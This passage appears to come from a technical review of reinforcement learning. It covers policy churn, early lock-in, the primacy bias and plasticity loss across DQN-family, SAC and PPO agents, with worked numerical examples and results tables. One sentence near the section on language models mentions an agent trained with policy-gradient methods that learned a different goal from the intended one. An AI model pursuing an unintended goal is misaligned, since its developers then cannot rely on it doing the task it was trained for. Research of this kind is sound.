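### Does instability erase early learning?

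The initial error persists in one version of the two-state example but not in the other. With a single weight, the instability amplifies the error, because after n updates w is its starting value times 1.08ⁿ. The weight therefore never changes sign, and anyone who knows w and n can calculate exactly where training started.

With the added parameter u, the starting value of w has almost no effect on the result. As long as w doesn't start at 0 and the steps are small, both estimates end at 0 and u ends between 2.9 and 3. The change in u is permanent, so the approximator now responds differently to new data, but a researcher who looked only at the final estimates would conclude that the swing had no lasting effect. If a new reward later raised the estimate for state 1, the estimate for state 2 would still rise with it, but by a different amount than before. In a deep network, a swing might change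 millions of weights in this way without any sign in the final value estimates.

On Atari, the swings came mostly at the start of training, when value estimates grew exponentially before returning to a plausible range. Agents at that stage have learned little that a swing could erase. The 2018 runs therefore show that agents can recover from bad early values, which counts against the claim that an early overestimate must persist. They don't show how a similar swing would affect an agent that had already learned to play well.

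Agents can also lose skills they already have, as when a skilled agent collapses while learning only from another agent's play. In an early study of Tetris, a method that repeatedly evaluated its policy and switched to the greedy one improved very quickly and then got much worse. Wagner found evidence that this decline came mainly from numerical instability, though many researchers had attributed it to policy oscillation. Later methods of the same family were more stable but typically scored around 5,000 points. A method that searches directly over the weights reached 300,000 to 900,000 with the same features, so the early decline was no sign that the agent was moving toward a better policy.

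An agent that learns from its own play can recover from errors because it tries the actions that it overestimates and corrects their estimates. These corrections lead it to a policy that the rewards support, which may differ from the one it had before. On the 5 × 5 grid, an agent could recover its full score by going up first or by going left first. If an agent's score returns to its old level after a swing, the agent may therefore have kept its old habits or learned new ones.

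To tell these apart, researchers could run the action lock-in test on copies of the agent saved just before a large swing and after the score has recovered. Van Hasselt and colleagues recorded the largest estimates and the scores, which show when a swing happened and how much the score fell, but not whether the agent acted the same way afterward as it had before.

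## How churn changes the experience an agent collects

According to the data version of early lock-in, an agent's early actions limit what enters its replay buffer, and so what it can learn later. Training makes its estimates more accurate in the situations it already visits, but the buffer has no data to correct the estimates that keep it away from other situations.

A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* expects this influence of behavior on training data to be the main source of path dependence that matters for the safety of future systems. The commenter expects it by default in reinforcement learning, but not when a model learns to predict a fixed body of text, because the model's behavior doesn't change that text. The comment offers no experiment. Another commenter notes that reinforcement learning runs often end up quite different when only the random seed changes.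 The influence of behavior on training data would explain this, but so would different starting weights.

Churn could weaken the loop, because an agent whose preferred actions keep changing should reach more states.

### How behavior can starve learning

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact analysis of how an agent's behavior and the data it learns from affect each other in a tiny problem. The agent faces one of two situations and picks one of two actions. The action that matches the situation gives a reward of 1, and the other gives 0. The agent learns with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that makes an action more likely after it brings a reward. The agent learns nothing from a wrong action because it gets no reward, so an agent that is right 1% of the time learns from only 1% of its attempts.

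The agent's policy also has one parameter that both situations share, a general preference for one action over the other, so getting better in one situation makes it worse in the other. If J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of choosing correctly in the two situations, then with very small steps and no sampling noise, J₁ changes at the rate

2 · J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁) · J₂(1 − J₂)

and J₂ follows the same formula with the roles swapped. If J₁ is 0.1 and J₂ is 0.5, J₂ rises at a rate of about 0.10 while J₁ falls at 0.006. The skill that starts ahead suppresses the other one. If J₁ is down to 0.01 by the time J₂ reaches 0.99, J₁ does start to rise, but only at a rate of 0.0001, a thousand times more slowly than J₂ did.

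The early advantage is temporary because the only stable end point is to be right in both situations, but reaching that point can take a very long time. Of the simulated runs that started from poor performance, 20% hit a plateau where the total improved at a rate of 0.00001 or less. Runs with eight situations had more plateaus, each lasting exponentially longer than the one before. If training stops during a plateau, the agent is in practice locked in.

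The plateaus disappeared when the agent chose its actions uniformly at random during training, because it then kept collecting useful experience from every situation. Churn would have a similar effect if it varied a value-based agent's behavior enough.

### Removing random actions, churn or both

Schaul and colleagues tested this in their 2022 study of churn, using Atari games, which are nearly deterministic. In their setup, the only randomness in the game itself is a pause of random length, from 0 to 30 steps, at the start of each episode, so a fixed greedy policy can produce at most 31 different episodes of each game. Any further variety must come from random actions or changes in the policy.

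They trained DoubleDQN on the same 15 games as before, in four versions. In two, the agent took no random actions after the first 2% of training. In two, the target network chose the actions instead of the online network. The online network still learned and churned as usual, but the agent's behavior changed only when the target network did, every 120,000 frames (7,500 updates).

| | 1% random actions | No random actions after the first 2% |
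|---|---|---|
| **Online network acts** | Standard agent | Still learns well in many games |
| **Target network acts** | Scores sometimes drop | Learning often collapses |

When the standard agent took no random actions, churn alone often gave it enough exploration. Without churn or random actions, it usually explored too little. Letting the target network choose the actions greatly reduces the variety of policies behind the agent's data. The replay buffer's million records normally come from about 250,000 successive versions of the policy, but from only about 33 when the target network acts.

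Acting with the target network also means acting on slightly outdated knowledge. The researchers think this matters little, because a delay of 120,000 frames is only 0.06% of a run, and shifting the learning curve by that much would barely change it.

This is good evidence that churn widens an agent's experience, but weaker evidence against *early* lock-in. All four versions began with the same 4 million frames of mostly random play, enough to fill the replay buffer once. Those frames are gone from the buffer 4 million frames later, but the network has already learned from them. The experiment shows that churn can keep a run going after a varied start, but not whether it can make up for a narrow one.

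R2D2, the agent with memory, coped less well without random actions, and its performance seemed to suffer in about half of the 15 games, even though it churns at a similar rate. Schaul and colleagues give two likely reasons. R2D2 has no initial random phase, and it makes only about 40,000 updates in a run, compared with DoubleDQN's ten million, so it acts on far fewer different policies. It also plays 192 games in parallel with nearly the same network, which yields many similar records if nothing random separates them.

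### How much churn exploration needs

To find out how much of the churn is useful, the researchers added a third network used only for acting. They copied the online network into it at different intervals and left the target network's schedule alone, so that changing the behavior wouldn't also change the stability of learning. Refreshing the acting network about every 1,000 updates, or four and a half minutes of game time, kept most of the benefit, although some games gained from more frequent refreshes.

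The agent therefore needs perhaps a hundredth or a thousandth of the policies that DoubleDQN produces. Advantage Learning also supports this, since it reduces churn by widening action gaps, yet scored higher than ordinary double Q-learning on five games without random actions. A churn rate of 9% per update is thus a poor measure of how much churn increases the variety of the data, because most of the million changes per state add nothing that much slower turnover wouldn't.

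Churn also explores differently from random actions. A random action lasts one step, and the greedy actions that follow often undo it. A change in the greedy action can last for several visits to a state and extend to similar states, so the agent may try an alternative consistently. Churn mostly favors actions that the agent already rates almost as highly as the best one, which helps in games where a wrong move is deadly. On Phoenix, Clark and colleagues' finished agent scored 330,000 with purely greedy play but only 194,000 when 1% of its actions were random.

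But their agent also shows that churn isn't always enough. Even with noisy networks, which add learned randomness to their weights, it explored too little in some games until they added random actions with ε-greedy. They kept both methods but switched off ε-greedy halfway through training.

### Where churn fades

Churn can free an agent from a bad habit only if it continues while the agent has that habit. Results from two games in the 2022 study suggest that churn may not continue then.

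In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only by reaching the other side. Two of the three runs collapsed to zero, and these churned much less than the successful one. A likely explanation is that when an agent never scores, its targets are all close to zero and its estimates soon are too, so the errors that drive churn shrink. The data loop would then have suppressed the churn that was supposed to break it. Low churn could instead have led to the collapse, and three runs are too few to tell.

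In Pong, churn continued after the agent had mastered the game, but it eventually seemed to decay in runs without random actions. A greedy agent in a deterministic game keeps seeing the same few matches, so its estimates for them can settle. Random actions keep adding records that don't match the current estimates, and training on those records changes the greedy action in other states. Random actions therefore partly sustain churn, so the two are not independent sources of exploration.

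Settling on a policy does no harm in Pong, since the agent is already playing about as well as possible. If an agent settled on a mediocre policy, that would be lock-in, and it could happen even after high churn earlier in the run.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

An agent's learning depends on more than the variety of its data. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained DoubleDQN agents in pairs. The active agent played and learned as usual. The passive agent started with different weights and never played during training, but it learned from the same batches in the same order. The design copies a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled its own movement developed normal vision.

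Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally learned much worse than its partner, a result known as the *tandem effect*. Suppose the active agent correctly values left at 2.0 and right at 1.0, so it goes right only on rare random moves. The passive agent, because its weights are different, values right at 2.3. An agent in control would go right, get less reward than it predicted, and lower its estimate. The passive agent rarely sees data from going right, so its error persists, and it goes right every time the researchers test it.

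Several variations support this explanation. The passive agent did relatively better when the active one took more random actions, and worse when it trained more on the same data. Giving the passive agent its partner's training targets closed only a little of the gap, so bootstrapping worsens the problem but isn't its main cause. Letting the passive agent generate 10% to 20% of its own data helped a lot, and 50% eliminated the gap.

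An agent that acts on its own estimates corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates, because it avoids the actions it underestimates. This leaves it open to data lock-in when a habit rests on an underestimate, as in the lever example. Churn helps with an underestimate only if the error is small enough for an update to make that action the highest-ranked.

The tandem experiments are also evidence against the idea that an agent's data determine its behavior. After 100 million steps with identical training data, the active and passive agents preferred different actions in over 75% of states on average. Copies of R2D2 that are 100 updates apart differ in fewer states, so churn alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the tandem agents.

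Ostrovski and colleagues also used the frozen-agent setup that Schaul and colleagues later borrowed, in which an exact copy of an agent keeps learning from the frozen original's play. The copy's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. If behavior simply reinforced itself through data, the copy should have kept its policy, since it was learning from a steady supply of good play by that same policy. Schaul and colleagues think churn may partly explain the decline, because the copy can't find out which of an update's many changes were bad.

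This also makes the four-way experiment harder to interpret. When the target network acts and there are no random actions, the online network learns for 7,500 updates at a time without acting on its own latest estimates. The collapse could therefore come from errors in those estimates going uncorrected, as well as from a lack of variety in the data. Comparing two agents with equally varied data, only one of which acts on its own estimates, would separate these causes.

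Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) came close to that comparison in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*. They trained groups of ten DoubleDQN-style agents that shared one replay buffer, so each agent generated only a tenth of the data it learned from. In most of the 55 Atari games tested, the individual members did worse than a single agent trained on the same amount of data. Letting the members vote on each action often made up for the loss, but that gain came from voting, not exploration.

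Lin and colleagues then paired an active agent that generated 90% of the data with a passive one that generated 10%. The passive agent fell behind by about as much as the group members did, so having only a small share of self-generated data is enough to cause the loss. But the group members still outperformed the passive agent, even though they learned from data generated by a wider mix of other policies. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that visiting more states is probably very useful, and leave a rigorous test to future work.

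The tandem effect also appears in agents that learn a model of their environment. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025), passive agents trained their world models on the same data as active agents, step by step, but did not correct their own mistakes as the active agents did. The suggested reason is that a passive agent starts with different weights, makes different mistakes, and so needs different data to correct them.

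### Acting steadily despite churn

If agents needed churn to explore, smoothing it out of their behavior should hurt them. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that it doesn't have to, with an agent called MEME that builds on Agent57 and smooths out churn in this way. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the average human score on all 57 Atari games, which took it 78 billion frames, and MEME did the same in 390 million.

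Kapturowski and colleagues treat churn as a problem because it makes training targets noisier and cuts multi-step sequences short. They add a second output to the network, a policy head, that learns to predict the greedy action. Suppose the greedy action in some state is left after 90% of updates and right after the other 10%. The policy head learns probabilities of roughly 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent takes the more probable action, so it goes left nearly every time even though the greedy action under the Q-values keeps switching. The training program also skips the policy head's update for a state if its prediction has already moved too far from an older copy's.

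MEME also cuts recorded sequences less often. It tolerates small differences in value, so a switch between two nearly tied actions doesn't interrupt the sequence.

In tests on eight games, removing the policy head made learning less stable and slower in some games. In others, the agent became more likely to settle on a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves although a much better one exists. If churn in behavior kept agents from getting stuck, one would expect the opposite. Tang and Berseth likewise found that a penalty on churn usually improved learning.

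The two results fit the four-way experiment if exploration can come from sources other than churn. MEME gets variety from a family of policies that it trains in parallel. Each policy gives a different weight to an intrinsic reward, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and a controller chooses which policy plays based on recent scores. MEME can therefore do without the variety that comes from churn, which a DoubleDQN agent needs if it takes no random actions.

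### When churn can break the loop

Churn breaks the data loop most easily when a better action has almost the same estimated value as the current one and a single change reveals its advantage. The agent stores the new action in its buffer, raises the action's estimated value, and keeps choosing it. Churn is much less useful when the better behavior requires many coordinated steps that each look worse than the alternative.

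Suppose a reward comes only after ten specific actions in a row, none of which is currently greedy. A DoubleDQN run contains about 50 million decisions.

| Source of exploration | Chance of all ten actions per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1% random actions, 18 to choose from | about 3 in 10³³ |
| Churn makes each action greedy 10% of the time, independently | 1 in 10 billion |
| Churn makes all ten greedy together, 10% of the time | 1 in 10 |

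Independent churn is far better than random actions but would still most likely never find the reward, whereas churn that affects all ten states together would find it almost immediately. Churn could affect them together if the task is to walk down a long corridor, where the states look alike and need the same action, so one update can change them all. This is much less likely if each step needs a different action, such as climbing a ladder, jumping over an enemy and then going back for a key. Schaul and colleagues accordingly describe the kind of consistent behavior that churn produces as necessary for this sort of exploration, but perhaps not sufficient.

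Even the 10% in the table applies only if the needed actions are close in value to the greedy ones. If an easier reward nearby has already given the greedy actions clearly higher values, updates will rarely close the gap, and the agent will keep collecting the easy reward. If the agent has never received a reward, the gaps between action values are small, but the failed Freeway runs suggest that there may also be little churn.

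The hardest games for MEME were of this type. Private Eye, Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge were among the last in which it passed the human score, and Kapturowski and colleagues suggest that agents may need a very large number of episodes there before they produce any useful experience. Other strong agents, such as MuZero, do well on most Atari games but fail on Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge, despite much more training than DoubleDQN.

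*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) removes exploration's dependence on the agent's current policy. A separate search, guided by uncertainty instead of a policy, first looks for successful trajectories. A policy then learns from them, using a curriculum that works backwards from the end of each trajectory. The agent's early behavior can't keep useful states out of its data, because the search has already put them there.

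## Early experience that keeps its effect while actions keep changing

An agent can fail to learn from useful data in its replay buffer because earlier training has reduced its network's ability to learn. More varied behavior doesn't help in this case. Researchers have tested this lock-in of learning capacity more directly than the lock-in of actions.

### The primacy bias

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), who named the primacy bias, attribute it to overfitting, in which a network matches a few early records so closely that it does badly on others.

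*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests an extreme case by training SAC on a task in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to run. The standard agent makes one update per step. In a variant called *heavy priming*, the agent collected 100 records, made 100,000 updates on them, and then continued with standard training. It never recovered, even after collecting and training on almost a million new records. Nobody would train an agent this way in practice, so the experiment shows only that early overfitting can do lasting damage, not that it usually does.

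Their second experiment used a less extreme agent, which made nine updates per step from the beginning and performed poorly. The researchers then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights and the same settings. The new agent improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance.

The data can't explain the first agent's failure, because the second agent succeeded with the same data. The high number of updates can't explain it alone either, because both agents made nine per step. The two agents differ in what their networks trained on first. The failing agent made its early updates on a nearly empty buffer, while the new one had a large and varied buffer from its first update. The damage must therefore lie in the weights that the failing agent's early updates produced. (The new agent also started with a fresh optimizer, but in other experiments resetting the optimizer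 made almost no difference.)

The buffer didn't come from the heavily primed agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether that agent's million records would have been good enough to learn from. The new agent also collected its own data, which may have been better than the data it inherited. This may be why the result is the reverse of the tandem effect, where the passive agent never acted on its own estimates during training.

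An agent that was being trained to swing up a pole from camera images shows the same problem. It made no progress, but the researchers found that about 2% of the attempts in its buffer had reached the goal, so the network had failed to learn from successes that exploration had already found.

### What resets recover

If the damage is in the weights, replacing them should help. Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset the last layers of an agent's networks to new random weights but kept the replay buffer. They tried this on SPR, a descendant of Rainbow, and on two agents that control simulated robots. SAC learns from a direct description of the robot's state, and DrQ learns from images. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

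| Agent | Tasks | What they reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games, little training data | last of 5 layers | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| SAC | simulated robots | whole networks | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | simulated robots | last 3 of 7 layers | 569 | 762 |

The gains are between 26% and 34%, although the confidence intervals for SAC overlap slightly. After each reset, the score dropped and then usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Recovery depended on keeping the buffer, and emptying it at each reset badly hurt performance. In some tasks, such as a one-legged robot learning to hop, the agent then did better than before the reset. In others it only returned to its old level, so the primacy bias doesn't affect every task.

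Resets helped more when agents made more updates per environment step. SAC did best with 32 updates per step, and at that rate resets more than doubled its score. Resets raised SPR's score by over 40% at four updates per step. The DoubleDQN agent with 9% churn on Atari makes one update for every four actions, 1/128 of the rate at which SAC benefited most, so the primacy bias may be much weaker in that agent.

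The effect of the update rate also counts against the idea that frequent change protects an agent from its early experience. An agent that makes 32 updates per step can change its policy 32 times before it sees anything new, yet early experience does more harm at this rate than at lower ones. Nikishin and colleagues didn't measure churn, so we don't know how many of those updates changed the agents' actions.

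Resets also fixed some extreme value estimates that, unlike most on Atari, didn't come down by themselves. In a task where a simulated robot learns to stand, DrQ's estimates stayed far too high for hundreds of thousands of steps, and the agent scored close to zero. With resets, it learned a nearly optimal policy. Unstable value estimates can therefore lock an agent into failure.

### Atari agents that stop learning

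Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied value-based agents over much longer periods, with some experiments running for 50 days. A Rainbow agent played five or ten Atari games in a fixed cycle, 20 million frames at a time. The researchers did not reset the weights or the replay buffer between games. The buffer held a million frames, so frames from each new game soon replaced those from the previous one.

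Abbas and colleagues found that a Rainbow agent did fairly well the first time it played a game. Each time it returned to the game, it learned more slowly and usually ended with a worse policy, and eventually it did not improve at all. They compared it with an idealized agent that starts from scratch at every visit and so always repeats its first learning curve. Rainbow fell further and further below this baseline, and plain DQN degraded in the same way.

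They then examined the network during repeated visits to the game Alien. In the first half of the tenth visit, the weights moved only 20% as far as in the first half of the first visit. For an agent that played only Alien for the same number of frames, the figure was 75%. The cycling agent still had large errors to correct, but its gradients had nearly vanished.

The cause appears to be the network's rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. While a unit outputs zero, no gradient reaches the weights that feed it, so training can't adjust them. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the units in the later layers were active.

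Abbas and colleagues replaced each ReLU with a CReLU, a pair of ReLUs that take the input and its negative. An input of −3 produces 0 and 3 instead of just 0, so a gradient can always pass through one of the pair. With CReLU, Rainbow matched or beat its first-visit performance on later visits to all five games. CReLU gave no comparable advantage when agents trained on a single game, so it seems to have preserved the network's ability to learn rather than improved the network in general.

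Rainbow also forgot each game between visits and had to relearn it every time it returned, with or without CReLU. An agent with ordinary ReLUs therefore lost the behavior it had learned but kept the damage that learning had done to its network. This is direct evidence against the premise that early training has no lasting effects if early actions don't persist.

The experiments used only five runs per setting, and the researchers say the results show that such failures can occur, not that they always will. The damage also depended on what changed. When the agent cycled through variants of a single game, its performance declined in Breakout, improved in Freeway and mostly held up in Space Invaders.

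Abbas and colleagues didn't measure churn either, but it probably fell as their agents lost plasticity. If the gradients are close to zero and the weights hardly move, the outputs can't change much in any state.

### How churn can rise as plasticity falls

Tang and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which churn grows as plasticity falls because the NTK matrix loses rank. The rank is the number of independent ways training can change the network's outputs. An update on one input changes the output for any input by the product of the step size, the error and the kernel value for the two inputs.

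Consider a network with one output for each of two states, A and B. The output is the value of going left minus the value of going right, so the greedy action is left if the output is positive and right if it is negative. The correct outputs are 1 in A and −1 in B. Both start at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the updates alternate between the two states. Now compare two kernel matrices:

| Full rank | A | B | | Rank one | A | B |
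|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | | **A** | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | | **B** | 1 | 1 |

The first update trains on A, where the error is 1, and raises A's output by 0.5. B's output doesn't change with the full-rank matrix, but with the rank-one matrix it also rises by 0.5, away from its target of −1. B's error is then −1.5, so the second update lowers both outputs by 0.75 and undoes the gain in A.

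| After update | Trained on | Full rank: output in A | Full rank: output in B | Rank one: output in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | B | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3 | A | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.38 |
| 4 | B | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.31 |
| 20 | B | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.33 |

With full rank, the network learns both states, and neither greedy action changes after the second update. With rank one, the output swings between about 0.33 and −0.33 forever. From the second update on, every update changes the greedy action in both states. This is a policy churn of 100%, about eleven times DoubleDQN's average on Atari. Yet this agent can never learn to go left in A and right in B, because every update moves both outputs by the same amount. A smaller step size would shrink the swings but would not separate the two outputs.

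An all-zero matrix also prevents learning, but churn is zero because no update changes any output. The Atari agents with inactive units were close to this case. Plasticity can therefore disappear with very high churn or almost none.

Real networks have much larger matrices and lose only part of their rank. Tang and colleagues explain the loss in three steps:

1. Near its random initial weights, a network has no plasticity problem. But the data from the first task are limited, and gradient descent tends to fit them with a simple function. It does so partly by giving different inputs similar gradients, which lowers the rank.
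2. When the task changes, the network has to learn new outputs from these weights instead of fresh ones. An update on one input now changes the outputs for many others, including some that need to move the other way.
3. This makes learning less stable and the fit worse, and continued training reduces the rank further. Churn and rank loss thus reinforce each other from task to task.

Early training has limited what the network can learn later, which is a form of entrenchment. High churn in such a network is a symptom of that limit, so it isn't evidence that the agent is adaptable.

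### Testing the explanation with C-CHAIN

To test this explanation, Tang and colleagues developed C-CHAIN, which extends CHAIN, Tang and Berseth's churn penalty, to sequences of tasks. Besides adjusting the step size, the penalty should protect the rank by weakening the kernel between different inputs.

The researchers looked for these effects in PPO agents playing Starpilot, a space shooter from the ProcGen suite. They measured approximate rank as the number of singular values needed to make up 99% of their total. The ordinary agent's rank was unstable and fell overall, while kernel values between different batches grew sharply. With C-CHAIN, the rank stayed high and these values stayed small. In Starpilot and another game, Chaser, they also split the penalty's gradient into a part that changes the step size and a part that doesn't. Each part helped by itself, but the second helped more,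 which suggests that reducing interference matters more than adjusting the step size.

They then compared scores in 24 continual learning environments. The Gym Control sequences add a different random disturbance to the agent's observations in each task. Each ProcGen game contributes five levels, with two million steps per level. The remaining sequences either require simulated bodies to move in different ways, such as standing, then walking, then running, or switch between three MinAtar games. For comparison, an "oracle" agent restarted from random weights at every change of task.

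| Benchmark | Base agent | Ordinary agent | Reset at every task | C-CHAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym Control, sum over 4 environments | PPO | −1,157 | −147 | −221 |
| ProcGen, sum over 16 games | PPO | 55.0 | 70.8 | 101.8 |
| Walker | PPO | 305 | 396 | 473 |
| Quadruped | PPO | 250 | 235 | 315 |
| Dog | PPO | 130 | 137 | 174 |
| MinAtar, 3 games in a row | DoubleDQN | 22.0 | not reported | 29.5 |

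C-CHAIN had the highest average in 14 of the 16 ProcGen games, ahead of six other methods for preserving plasticity, though some of its leads were smaller than the standard errors. It also beat the oracle there, which had a fresh network for each level. Tang and colleagues suggest that the oracle still lost plasticity within each level as its policy and data changed. They think C-CHAIN also carried skills over in the Dog sequence, for example from standing to walking. If so, the agents with less churn kept more of the useful skills they had learned early and were also better at learning new ones.

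Reducing churn may slow early learning when an agent still has to explore. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the C-CHAIN agent started slowly and then improved steadily, while ordinary PPO learned faster at first but then collapsed. The researchers suggest that C-CHAIN's penalty on churn slows the spread of exploratory behavior from one state to others.

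C-CHAIN's weakest results came from supervised learning. On a sequence of MNIST tasks in which every image gets a random label, it raised average accuracy from 15% to 25%. L2 Init, a method that pulls the weights back towards their initial values, reached 86%. Churn therefore doesn't explain most of the plasticity loss in that setting. Tang and colleagues suggest that churn matters more in reinforcement learning because it feeds back into the targets, but they leave a closer study to future work.

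### Results from 2026

The architecture in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* builds similar protection into the network itself. Its layers, called InterpLayers, each combine a learned pathway with a fixed one that has no trainable weights. In the paper's theoretical analysis, the fixed pathway limits churn and keeps the rank of the kernel matrix from collapsing. In experiments with several kinds of changing data, these networks performed about as well as the best existing methods. This fits Tang and colleagues' account, but because the layers affect both churn and rank, we can't tell from the scores whether churn itself does any harm.

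*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the C-CHAIN study, identifies a second possible cause that doesn't involve churn. Suppose an agent keeps every episode. After k episodes, the newest one makes up 1/k of the buffer. If the network already fits the older episodes, only the new one produces a gradient, and that gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The thousandth episode therefore has a hundredth of the initial effect of the tenth. Old experience outweighs new experience because there is more of it, even if the rank of the kernel matrix is intact.

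The exact 1/k result leaves out changes in bootstrapped targets, which give the network new errors on old records too. It also assumes that the buffer keeps growing, but in an agent that stores only its latest million records, the share of the newest experience eventually stops shrinking. Wu and colleagues' remedy, drawing older records less often, improved the performance of TD3, SAC and Double DQN.

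*Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind C-CHAIN, gives the clearest comparison between a value-based agent, DQN, and a policy-gradient agent, PPO. In its gridworld, an agent collects colored mushrooms but sees only a small area around itself. Every 250,000 steps, the rewards change without warning, so that the rewarding region becomes harmful and the other region becomes rewarding. The researchers ran each agent 30 times.

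DQN got slightly worse over many switches, while PPO got much worse. To check that the agents were still adapting, the researchers stopped all learning after five million steps, or 20 reward periods. Both agents then did worse, because each could collect mushrooms effectively in only one of the two regions. So even PPO had still been learning something, although it had lost much of its ability to learn.

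The best remedies differed between the two agents:

- For DQN, CReLU, L2 Init and a method that resets inactive units all helped significantly, mostly by speeding up adaptation after a switch.
- For PPO, L2 Init completely prevented the loss of plasticity.
- A version of PPO with a recurrent network, which can remember what it saw earlier, also showed no loss of plasticity and scored highest of all the learning agents.

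The PPO result fits earlier work. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) found that plasticity loss is widespread in agents that learn only from their current policy's data. Several remedies from other settings failed in these agents, and some were worse than doing nothing.

At least two differences between the experiments may explain why DQN declined only mildly while Abbas and colleagues observed a collapse. Rainbow had to switch between entirely different games, while the mushroom world alternated between two sets of rewards. All the basic agents in the *Forager* experiments also used layer normalization, which appears to protect plasticity. The 2026 result shows that a value-based agent can remain able to learn for a long time, but it doesn't show that churn was the reason, because the researchers didn't measure churn.

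### What remains correlational

The evidence that churn rises as plasticity falls covers fewer cases than the theory does. Tang and colleagues measured the kernel in PPO's policy network on a single game, and each entry in their matrix compares the gradients of two small batches rather than two individual inputs. Their one test on a value-based agent, DoubleDQN on MinAtar, compares only scores, so it is still an open question whether DoubleDQN's kernel matrix also loses rank as its churn grows.

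The improvement from C-CHAIN doesn't show that churn causes poor learning, either, because the penalty reduces churn, preserves rank and changes the step size at once. High churn could damage the network, or rank loss could cause both the churn and the poor learning. Splitting the penalty's gradient in two separated the change in step size from the other effects, but didn't separate churn from rank. A stronger test would reduce churn without affecting rank, and separately preserve rank without reducing churn.

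The connection between the primacy bias and plasticity loss is also an inference. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) says the primacy bias "could be due to" loss of plasticity, and Abbas and colleagues also hypothesize that the two are instances of one underlying problem. The heavily primed agent learned badly from new data, but Nikishin and colleagues didn't measure its rank or count its inactive units in that experiment.

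None of these studies measured both churn and the persistence of specific early behavior in the same runs. Abbas and colleagues came closest when they inferred from scores that Rainbow had to relearn each game, but an agent can score badly while still taking many of its old actions. Nikishin and colleagues showed that agents quickly regain their scores after a reset, but did not show whether they return to the same actions.

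Researchers could add the missing measurements to the cycling Atari experiment by recording, at each visit to a game, how many greedy actions change after a single update, how often the agent still agrees with a copy saved on its first visit, and how fast it learns compared with a fresh network. If learning slowed while churn stayed high and agreement fell to the level of an unrelated agent, this would show within a single run that learning capacity can lock in without actions locking in.

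## Policy-gradient agents and language models

The argument from churn generalizes from value-based agents to all reinforcement learning agents. But many agents don't choose the action with the highest estimated value. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and developers use them to train language models on rewards. A well-known example of an agent that learned a different goal from the intended one was also trained with these methods.

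### Flipping a choice and shifting a probability

Suppose a value-based agent estimates the values of two actions as 0.51 and 0.49. An update that raises the second estimate by 0.03 changes the greedy action, so the policy change W in that state is 1. Suppose instead that a policy-gradient agent takes the same two actions with probabilities of 51% and 49%. If an update moves two percentage points from the first action to the second, W is only 0.02. The most probable action has changed too, but the agent behaves almost as it did before.

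How far one update moves a probability also depends on where it starts. These agents usually give each action a score and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) derives the approximate change in the probability of a sampled action y:

Δπ(y) ≈ η · A · π(y) · Σ (1[j = y] − π(j))²

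Here η is the step size and A is the advantage, which is how much better the result was than expected. The sum runs over all actions j, and 1[j = y] is 1 for the sampled action and 0 for the others. With two actions, the sum is 2(1 − π(y))². If η · A is 0.08, one update has the following effect:

| Probability of the sampled action before | After |
|---|---|
| 49% | 51.0% |
| 10% | 11.3% |
| 1% | 1.16% |
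| 99% | 99.002% |

Policy-gradient updates change a nearly undecided policy most and a confident one hardly at all, which makes a bad habit harder to break. Suppose an agent with two actions takes the worse one 99% of the time. It rarely tries the better action, and each success barely raises that action's probability. At the same step size, and if the worse action never produces an advantage of its own, the agent needs about 35 successes, and nearly 700 visits to the state, to bring the better action to 50%. A value-based agent can change its greedy action after a single rewarded move. A stochastic policy may therefore churn less than a greedy one and hold on to early habits more firmly.

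### Churn in IMPALA and the end of training

Schaul and colleagues suggested that policies might change much less in actor-critic agents, either because stochastic policies change more smoothly or because penalties keep each new policy close to the previous one. PPO also limits how far the policy moves from the previous one, but churn can carry it past that limit.

Their one preliminary test, however, suggests that churn isn't limited to greedy policies. They trained IMPALA, an actor-critic agent, on a subset of Atari games with five seeds each. They measured how much probability shifted between actions and the share of states in which the most probable action changed. Policy change was comparable to that of the other Atari agents, although they had expected the first measure to be smaller for a stochastic policy. The comparison is rough because the agents' updates differ in size.

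IMPALA's policy change also fell to zero by the end of training, unlike DoubleDQN's. The researchers attribute this to the learning rate, which they gradually lowered to zero. At a learning rate of zero, updates no longer change the policy, no matter when the agent learned it. The decline in churn therefore doesn't show that the agent had found a policy it would have kept at a higher learning rate. Two copies saved near the end of such a run will agree almost perfectly, even if the agent would start to change again once the rate was raised.

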